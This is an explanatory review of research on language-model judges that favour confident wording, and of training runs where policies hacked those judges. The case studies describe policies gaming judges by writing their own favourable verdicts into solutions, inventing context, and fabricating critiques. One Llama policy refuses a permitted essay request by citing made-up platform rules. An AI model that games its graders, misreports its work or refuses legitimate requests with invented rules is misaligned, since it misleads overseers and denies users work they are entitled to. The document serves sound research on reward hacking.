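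When the judge graded answers one at a time, it was right on 99.8% of both assertive and hedged answers. In an earlier pilot with 80 answers, it had accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik traced at least part of that gap to unnatural Hindi sentences that the judge could easily have misread. The gap disappeared after they rewrote the sentences and used many more questions.

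They then showed the judge two answers at a time and told it to pick the more correct one or declare a tie:

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When exactly one answer was right, the judge nearly always chose it, and confident wording changed the verdict in only 2 of 1,280 pairs. When both were right, confident wording determined almost every verdict, although the judge could have declared a tie. When both were wrong, the judge usually declared a tie, but otherwise it picked the assertive answer about four times as often as the hedged one.

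These results are strong evidence that a mild hedge need not affect the verdict of a judge that is given the correct answer, but much weaker evidence about judges that have to work out the answer themselves. If a judge can't tell which of two answers is right, confident wording may decide the verdict. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had no answer key, and they often preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged right one. Datta and Baitalik point out that short factual questions favour short, direct answers, so the preference for directness may be weaker in conversation or long explanations.

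### When a penalty for hedging is justified

Giving a hedged answer a lower score isn't always a mistake. When an answer is right, a hedge may lead the reader to check it unnecessarily, so the direct version is more useful. Fein and colleagues' ideal order lets a direct right answer score above a hedged right one. But Datta and Baitalik's judge was asked which answer was more correct, and when both were right, they were tied on that question. By Fein and colleagues' standard, its preference for the assertive answer would have been justified if it had been asked to reward usefulness.

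Marking down hedges also has a statistical basis when a judge can't check an answer, because models hedge wrong answers more often than right ones. This makes sense for grading a fixed set of answers, but less sense when the grade is used as a reward, because the policy can raise its score by deleting the hedge without correcting the error.

A short calculation shows what a judge needs to get right. Suppose the policy has a chance p of being right on some question, and can answer either directly or with a hedge. Two gaps in the judge's scores decide which pays better:

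- u, the cost of unnecessary doubt: how far a hedged right answer scores below a direct right one.
- m, the cost of misplaced confidence: how far a direct wrong answer scores below a hedged wrong one.

Compared with hedging, a direct answer gains u when it is right and loses m when it is wrong. On average, the direct answer scores higher when:

p × u > (1 − p) × m

If both costs are positive, this is the same as p > m / (u + m). The table shows what different judges would teach:

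| Cost of unnecessary doubt (u) | Cost of misplaced confidence (m) | A direct answer scores higher on average when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the policy is more than 50% likely to be right |
| 1 | 3 | the policy is more than 75% likely to be right |
| 0 | 1 | never |
| 1 | 0 | the policy has any chance of being right |
| 1 | −1 | always |

A judge that never penalises hedging therefore also trains policies badly, because the policy gains nothing by answering directly and may as well hedge everything. The judge should penalise both unnecessary hedging and misplaced confidence. In most of Fein and colleagues' tests, direct wrong answers beat hedged wrong ones, as in the last row. A policy trained on such a judge gets more reward for sounding sure, even when it rates its own answer as probably wrong.

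The penalty for unnecessary doubt should also be smaller than the reward for a correct answer. Otherwise the judge will rank a confident error above a hedged correct answer, as the judge in the Everest example did. How large the penalties for unnecessary doubt and misplaced confidence should be depends on the use. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title, so the judge should penalize misplaced confidence about the dose more heavily.

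None of these experiments tested whether judges penalise doubt that the answering model really had. The researchers added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, which is the best way to isolate the effect of wording. But this meant the hedges were no evidence of whether an answer was correct, whereas a model's own hedges usually are.

### Size, direction and dependence on the judge

Nearly every judge favoured answers without hedges. The clearest exceptions were GPT-4 Turbo on single answers and AllenAI's reward model on PlausibleQA, and both penalised hedges in other tests. The size of the bias varied much more than its direction. It was close to zero for GPT-4o-mini with an answer key and a mild hedge, about 23 points for a typical reward model without a key, and 47 points for Llama 3 8B with a key and EMBER's stronger hedges.

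An answer key helps but isn't always enough, and many tasks don't have one. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interview answers, giving hedged answers 2.61 on average and confident ones 3.28. Every model favoured the confident answers, by varying amounts. The models produced a score sheet for each interview, so grading answers separately doesn't reliably prevent the bias when there is no correct answer to compare them with.

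A high leaderboard rank offers little protection either. Skywork's Llama model topped RewardBench 2 when Fein and colleagues tested it, yet it lost more accuracy to hedges than AllenAI's model, which scored about 10 points lower on that benchmark. In some families, larger models were steadier. Llama 3 70B was far steadier than Llama 3 8B, for example, but GPT-4o rejected more hedged correct answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

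Judges that reason before giving a verdict may do better. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), reasoning made judges more consistent on every bias tested, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. The biases listed in the paper don't include one against hedging. In EMBER, written reasoning reduced that bias but didn't remove it.

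## Training runs in which models learned to look correct

Tests with rewritten answers show that a judge can favour a confident style, but they don't involve training a policy. In five published cases where a model was trained to maximise a judge's score, the reward kept rising after the answers had stopped improving, or even though they had never improved.

### Headings and invented context in factual answers

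*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case Su found by accident. The project was meant to teach models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at mathematics or general knowledge. Su trained four small open models with four reward mixtures each, for 16 runs. Part of the reward came from GPT-4o, which graded answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o had the correct answer each time and used a long grading prompt that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions. An answer earned 1 point if GPT-4o marked it correct and 0 otherwise.

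Fifteen runs looked normal. In the remaining run, Su trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. Its scores barely moved for about 400 steps. Within a few hundred more, the share of its answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, which Su used only for testing. A small model is unlikely to learn that many obscure facts by practising on other questions, so Su searched its answers for the reference answer or its main words.

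| Model | Test | GPT-4o marked correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Each test had 150 questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o accepted about 47 of the trained policy's answers, and about 40 of those did not contain the reference answer. If every answer without the reference counts as wrong, the judge's false-positive rate rose from about 1% before training to about 29% after. A word search can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but this one was probably not much too strict, because for the other models it found about as many correct answers as GPT-4o did, or more.

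Su's training curve shows about 95% for the same run because it also plots GPT-4o's verdicts, not accuracy. The 31.3% comes from a fixed sample of questions at the end of training. Su doesn't explain the gap. Randomness in the grading can't account for it, since five repeat gradings of the same answers gave between 32% and 34%. The curve and the final test may have used different answers, perhaps from different checkpoints or generation settings. The 31.3% is the safer figure, because Su checked those answers against the reference.

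The judge's errors were also stable across repeat gradings. Between 95% and 97% of the answers got the same grade all five times, so asking GPT-4o again and taking a majority vote would have changed very little.

The policy had learned to write its answers in a particular style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The answers were also longer, with bold text, bullet points and a labelled final answer. Su treats all of this as formatting, but an invented context section also adds claims, so GPT-4o may have accepted some answers because of the false background rather than their layout.

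To test layout separately, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to answers from several models without changing their content, then graded them again. A second test used a stronger OpenAI model, which the post labels both GPT-5 and o3.

| Answers from | Test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
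| Qwen3-4B trained on a mixture of rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on a mixture of rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the scores of the ordinary models by 7 to 17 points. Su concludes that GPT-4o is biased towards structured answers, and that the policy trained on HotpotQA gained nothing because its answers were already in the style GPT-4o scored highest. The second conclusion fits three of the four comparisons, but in the other, GPT-4o's reformatting raised that policy's SimpleQA score by 10 points, nearly as much as it raised any other model's.

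A more basic problem with the test is that GPT-4o could have replaced wrong names with the right ones while tidying the answers, since it can recall many facts that Qwen3-4B can't. A 12-point gain on SimpleQA is only 18 answers. Either better formatting or more corrections could explain the larger gains from the stronger model. Su could have settled this by counting how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer, but the post gives no such count.

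One result counts against the idea that corrections explain the gains. GPT-4o had originally rejected more than two-thirds of the hacking policy's SimpleQA answers, so there were plenty of errors to correct, yet the stronger model's rewrites slightly lowered the policy's score. But rewriting might also have removed features that made GPT-4o more likely to accept an answer, which would have hidden the benefit of any corrections. The reformatting test is therefore suggestive evidence about layout. The evidence that the policy hacked its reward doesn't depend on this test, because it comes from the gap between GPT-4o's verdicts and the reference answers.

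A single run also can't show how common the problem is. Of the 16 runs, 12 used GPT-4o's HotpotQA grades, and only four of those used nothing else. Su later switched to a five-line prompt for judging whether the predicted answer means the same as the correct one, and has not seen reward hacking in the many runs since. That is encouraging, but if one run in 12 goes wrong, there is still about an 18% chance of 20 clean runs in a row. Su also removed the randomness from the judge's output when he changed the prompt, so the shorter prompt may not fully explain the improvement.

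### Mathematical solutions that contained their own verdict

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set out to study reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge had no answer key, and it read the trained model's visible solution but not its private reasoning. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. Its instructions included a warning to ignore persuasive language.

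The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect developers to use one generation of models to train the next. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure accuracy.

At first the policy learned some mathematics. Its accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less informative during training. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a judge separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and 0 when it does no better than chance.

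The researchers found that the policy had started to write favourable verdicts into its solutions, as comments in the voice of the judge or of an opponent who had looked for mistakes. By 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% of the way through it almost always did. The policy also used authoritative language, relied on unproved shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

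One published solution, to the following problem, shows how this worked. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon?

The policy's solution counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, because each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or already typed. This assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. But the boss might deliver letter 9 later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places in the order, or be absent from it. Adding up these k + 2 possibilities over every possible pile gives 704.

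After reaching 128, the solution went on at length about how convincing it was. It described an imaginary opponent finding no flaws and an imaginary judge following the logic easily, and it predicted an "easy win". The real judge restated the argument and accepted the answer. In its restatement, the judge put letter 9 last in the afternoon, though the solution had put it first, and did not flag the difference.

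This is nearly pure self-endorsement, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the reward came from the praise. The solutions also contained shortcuts that a weak judge might have accepted without it. Removing only the praise and grading the solutions again would help separate the two effects.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two changes that might have made judging easier. They showed the judge two solutions side by side, so that a correct one might expose the errors in the other. The policy hacked this judge faster, because the judge chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. They also had the policy write its solution as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than before.

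### An opponent that learned to overstate its case

In the main experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the same model as both the solver and an opposing critic, which read each solution and wrote a short critique for the judge. The two roles split the reward, so if six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updated both roles but not the judge.

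| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Training with the answer key beat training with the judge alone by 4.7 points. Adding the critic recovered 2.1 of those points, or about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which may be the more useful result, because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy begins to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

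The solver also stopped doing most of what had fooled the judge before, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one published exchange, it wrongly assumed that a quantity could reach a lower bound. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the objection and rejected the solution. In another, the critic invented a flaw in a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the complaint.

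The 2.1-point advantage comes from few runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. In the runs with a critic, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking, so the critic may not account for all of the added stability.

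The critic learned its own ways to influence the judge. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but agreeing with the solver lowered its reward, and late in training it rarely agreed. It often pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, and it also quibbled about the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues allowed it 150 words, it became more aggressive and used bold type and emphatic language. Against a weaker judge, which had to answer briefly and without reasoning, it made up quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals.

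In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques in which the critic insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In early runs, they did not limit how much the critic could show the judge. The critiques grew long, the critic won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

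A confident solution can therefore make a judge accept a wrong answer, and a confident accusation can make it reject a right one. Learning to argue for the truth was harder. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic only when it led the judge to the correct verdict, and the critic improved slowly. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing that itself, so it had much more trouble persuading the judge than learning which solutions were right.

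All of this happened on problems with a single checkable answer. In advice or open-ended research, neither the critic nor the judge can check the answer by calculation, so a confident tone might matter more.

### Refusals that praised themselves

An answer key exposed the hacking in both Su's run and the DeepMind experiment. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger judge as the reference instead, and some of the trained policies fooled that judge too.

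Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as their reference judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, all based on Qwen3 models, to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained small policies against the smaller judges on a broad range of user requests.

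They first measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on answers that neither had influenced, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the resulting policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, immediate score with a rubric | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
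| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

Agreement was nearly useless for predicting which judges would produce high-scoring policies. The 8B judge without imitation and the 4B judge with it differed by only 0.1 points in agreement, but their policies received very different scores. The 14B judge with a rubric had the highest agreement in the table, yet the reference judge's scores for its policies still fell. Larger judges that scored immediately delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

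Liu and colleagues found reward hacking when they read the answers, although the reference scores alone suggested that the reasoning judges had solved the problem. One user had asked a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that help a person succeed. The policy refused, saying that a platform rule prohibited it from writing such things. It marked the response as finished, then added a note praising the refusal as correct and clearly explained. Finally, it listed made-up rules that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

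The reference judge treated the invented rules as real and gave the refusal a 9, the highest score. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They had already put rules against manipulative outputs in the judge's prompt, because early runs had produced some. Several changes aimed specifically at this pattern also failed to stop it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on the harder general questions.

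A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the same two sets. It had learned to invent user requirements that its own answer met, and to repeat that the answer was good. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as real and mark down the competing answer for missing them.

As in Su's run, the change came late and suddenly. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the point when the policies found an effective strategy. A developer watching only those scores would have concluded that the policies had suddenly become much better at the task.

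The strategy combined self-endorsement with false rules and text that made the praise look as if it came from outside the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether praise alone would have worked. Policies based on Qwen models also did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. The training judges had learned from the reference judge, so it isn't surprising that they shared some of its weaknesses. GPT-4.1's verdicts are stronger evidence that the weakness is more general.

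### Two narrower tests of style

Training a policy can change both its style and its ability, so it is hard to tell which change raised the reward. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by leaving the answering model unchanged. They trained a second model to write preambles, instructions that the answering model read before each question. The judge, Cohere's Command R+, saw the question and the answer but not the preamble. Its score from 1 to 10 was the second model's reward.

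The preambles raised the average score of Command R7B, the smallest answering model, from 7.29 to 7.93. Two larger models gained 0.35 and 0.16 points. The largest gains came on mathematics and reasoning, where the judge had reference answers. But across the three models, accuracy on those questions was 45.9% without preambles and 44.2% with them. Expert annotators rated Command R7B's answers in every subject without knowing which had used a preamble. Their average rating was 6.22 for answers without preambles and 6.24 for answers with them.

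The answers with preambles had their reasoning in separate paragraphs under clear headings. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that this layout explains the higher scores, though they did not test it separately. If they are right, the judge rewarded organisation even when it could compare the final answer with the correct one, much as GPT-4o did in Su's run.

Some preambles were ordinary advice. Alazraki and colleagues' conference slides include one that begins with the best way to "obtain a high mark", followed by an instruction to read the question carefully. Others were strings of nonsense that still raised scores, so reading a preamble would not always reveal how it affected the answers.

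For comparison, Alazraki and colleagues added a handwritten sentence to each answer claiming that most people thought it deserved the top rating. This barely changed the score Command R+ gave Command R7B, from 7.29 to 7.32, and it lowered the scores from three other judges. The learned preambles raised the scores from all three, although none of them had been used in training. Crude handwritten praise may therefore fail to raise scores from a judge that a learned style still influences.

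This attack shows that a judge's score can rise without any change in the underlying model. Because the attack was deliberate and used only a weak penalty on unusual preambles, it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce the same effect.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, removed the judge instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that they had written by hand:

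reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The reward formula used each feature's distance from the model's starting average, in standard deviations, capped at three in either direction. Nothing in the formula depended on the answer. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 whether it was right or wrong, while the average reward in the second half of training was about 1.0.

The policy learned to produce what the formula rewarded. On 320 test questions, its average response grew from 107 words to 193, and citations rose from 0.06 per response to 0.61. Overall accuracy fell from 50.0%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%, mainly because the policy mostly stopped giving answers. The share of responses that ended with a proper "yes" or "no" line fell from 90.0% before training to 10.9% afterwards.

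The length limit may have cut off the model's answers, which would be a simpler explanation than Sahoo and Shenk's view that the model learned to sound like a lawyer while avoiding commitment. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and they averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. The instructions put the answer on the last line, where it would be cut off first. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing the trained model again with a higher limit. Their claim that the model kept its legal ability is also uncertain, because its 65.7% accuracy is based on only the 35 or so questions it answered.

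The study used one model and one random seed. Its reward was also far cruder than a learned judge, which would probably detect a missing answer. The study is therefore an example of what happens when surface features make up the whole reward, not evidence that a learned judge would cause the same collapse.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Source of the reward | Apparent improvement | Independent evidence | Main uncertainty |
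|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su | GPT-4o with an answer key | SimpleQA answers marked correct rose from 5.3% to 31.3% | Answers containing the reference fell from 8.0% to 6.7% | One run, with no reported repeat |
| Kenton and colleagues, judge alone | A weaker model without an answer key | Reward kept rising | Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell | How much praise and tone contributed |
| Liu and colleagues | Judges that imitated a reference judge's reasoning | High scores from the reference judge and on Arena-Hard | The 100 outputs inspected used unfounded refusals | Whether self-endorsement works without false rules |
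| Alazraki and colleagues | Command R+ | Command R7B's score rose from 7.29 to 7.93 | Expert ratings were 6.22 and 6.24 | Whether layout was the cause |
| Sahoo and Shenk | A hand-written formula | More citations, jargon and words | Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% | Whether the length limit cut off the answers |

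## How optimisation finds and enlarges the bias

A judge's preference for confident answers, even if small, can determine how most of a policy's answers sound. The policy may not exploit the judge's largest bias first, because it can only be rewarded for things it already does at least occasionally.

### How a small bonus changes the best policy

The usual training objective rewards high scores and charges a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The policy that does best under this objective has an exact formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) the new policy's probability. The objective is the sum over all answers of:

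π(y) × r(y) − β × π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can only make one answer more likely by making others less likely. At the best policy, no such shift raises the total. This requires r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) to have the same value for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

For any two answers A and B, this means:

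new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the formula goes back to statistical physics and to control theory papers from 2005 and 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it. DPO is built on the same formula.

Suppose the judge adds 0.52 points to any confident answer, as in the earlier example of raters who could check only 60% of pairs. If the answers are otherwise equal in reward and β is 0.1, the odds of a confident answer grow by a factor of exp(5.2), or about 181. If the policy originally used a confident style 5% of the time, the odds rise from 0.053 to about 9.5, so it now uses that style 91% of the time.

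| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers in the style, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 181 | 91% |
| 0.05 | about 33,000 | 99.9% |

Halving β squares the multiplier, so a modest change in the penalty can turn an occasional behaviour into a nearly universal one. The bonus reflects only a mild preference, so the optimised policy is far more one-sided than the people whose choices it learned from.

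A real training run may stop well short of the best policy or settle on a different one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network can't represent every possible distribution over answers, so when β is small, training tends towards a policy that repeats a few high-scoring answers, even though the penalty was meant to preserve variety. Many recent experiments set β to zero, so only the length of training and the size of each update limit the drift.

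### When a confident error wins

Whether the confidence bonus also makes the policy less accurate depends on how well the judge can check the question. Suppose the judge gives 0.52 points for confidence and c points for correctness, where c is smaller when the question is harder to check. A confident wrong answer then outscores a hedged correct one whenever c is below 0.52.

The table assumes that the policy initially gives a hedged right answer 90% of the time and a confident wrong one 10% of the time, with β again at 0.1.

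| Credit for correctness (c) | Share of confident wrong answers at the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1.47 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.52 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 50% |
| 0 | 95% |

In the Everest example, the wrong answer scored 0.8 points more than the right one. Starting from the same 10%, it would reach 99.7%.

The same judge can therefore make a policy more accurate on questions the judge can check and less accurate on those it can't. Average accuracy might even rise, which would hide the damage. A real policy usually has a third option, which is to state the right answer confidently, and this scores best where the judge can recognise a right answer. The policy stops hedging in either case, but where the judge can't recognise a right answer, the policy ends up about as accurate as its confident answers were before optimisation.

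### Best-of-n selection and GRPO

Best-of-n selection enlarges a bias without any training. If the n answers are otherwise equal, even a bonus of 0.01 decides which one the developer keeps, and the chance that the winner has the favoured style is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the style's share of the policy's answers

A style that appears in 5% of answers wins 40% of the time when the judge picks from 10 answers, 79% from 30 and 99% from 100. Real answers also differ in quality, so a style with only a small bonus from the judge would win less often.

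Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, also compares each answer with the average of its group, but divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that answer:

advantage = (answer's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight equally good answers where one earns a bonus for style, that answer's advantage is 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. These figures are the same whether the bonus is 0.52 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. A slight bias can therefore have a large effect in groups where little else separates the answers. Similarly, when both answers were right, Datta and Baitalik's judge chose the assertive one almost every time.

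The division also matters when the judge only accepts or rejects answers. If it accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is again 2.47. If it accepts seven, each gets only 0.35. An answer that fools the judge therefore gets seven times as much advantage when all the other answers fail as when all but one of them pass.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation pushes a policy further towards a judge's preferences. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using reinforcement learning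 or best-of-n.

The smaller model's score kept climbing. The larger model's score rose at first, then peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let α and γ be constants fitted to the data. The true gain followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n: d × (α − γ × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − γ × log d)

Under the first formula, the policy has lost all its gains by the time its KL divergence reaches four times the value at the peak. Under the second, it has lost them at about 7.4 times that value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

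Larger reward models had a smaller γ, so quality fell more gently. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop drifting sooner, much as ending the run early would have, but didn't improve its true score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

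They attribute most of the decline to policies producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to prefer length and keeps preferring it after extra length has stopped helping. Confidence could work the same way, because a preference for unhedged answers stops being informative once the policy no longer hedges.

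The experiment can't detect a bias that comes from the raters. If people prefer confident answers, a model trained on their choices and used as the standard of true quality scores added confidence as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out cases where raters choose something that only appears to be what they want. True quality could therefore start to fall earlier for confident presentation than these curves suggest.

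Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much additional comparisons help. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. By that rule, 300,000 comparisons support only about twice the KL divergence and 1.4 times the gain that 600 do. They tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled answers rather than training a policy. The comparisons came directly from the standard, so the result doesn't cover rater bias, which more comparisons don't remove.

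Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point by a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. A small KL budget may therefore give little protection against the simplest biases.

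### Which flaws a policy exploits first

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model agreed with almost anything. The training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning will always optimise whichever objective is easiest to improve.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a way to measure how easy a judge's flaw is to exploit. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then rewards it. They call the product of these two rates the trick's exposure:

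exposure = starting policy's propensity × judge's false-positive rate

The researchers studied 14 kinds of degenerate answer to mathematics problems, including stray symbols, the opening words of a solution with nothing after them, and bare assertions that the answer is correct. None of these is a real attempt at the problem, so they are very different from a wrong answer in confident prose. The judges had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. On ordinary answers, the six judges the researchers measured were 93% to 99% accurate, but some of the judges accepted particular kinds of degenerate answer most of the time.

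The small policy almost never produced these tricks by itself (only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 groups), so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce each trick at a chosen rate. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps without a KL penalty. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2.

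In six further runs, they taught the policy only two tricks, chosen so that exposure predicted one and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. The table shows two of these runs, both with the same judge. Each training step had 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded answers per step is 256 times the exposure.

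| Run | Trick | Share of starting answers | Judge accepts | Rewarded answers expected per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims authority for being correct | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | exploited from step 60 |
| 1 | Claims that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | not exploited |
| 2 | Claims that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | exploited from step 60 |
| 2 | Imitates an official notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | not exploited |

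In the first two tricks, the response endorses itself without giving an answer. This judge accepted an empty claim of proof on 90% of problems, even though it was given the correct answer.

Exposure also predicted when a trick took hold. In the main runs, this happened after the trick had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time it took.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs where the policy had learned the tricks and trained on hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted trick received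 about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems. A trick also has to do better than the policy's average answer, which is harder when the judge already accepts most answers. But the two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

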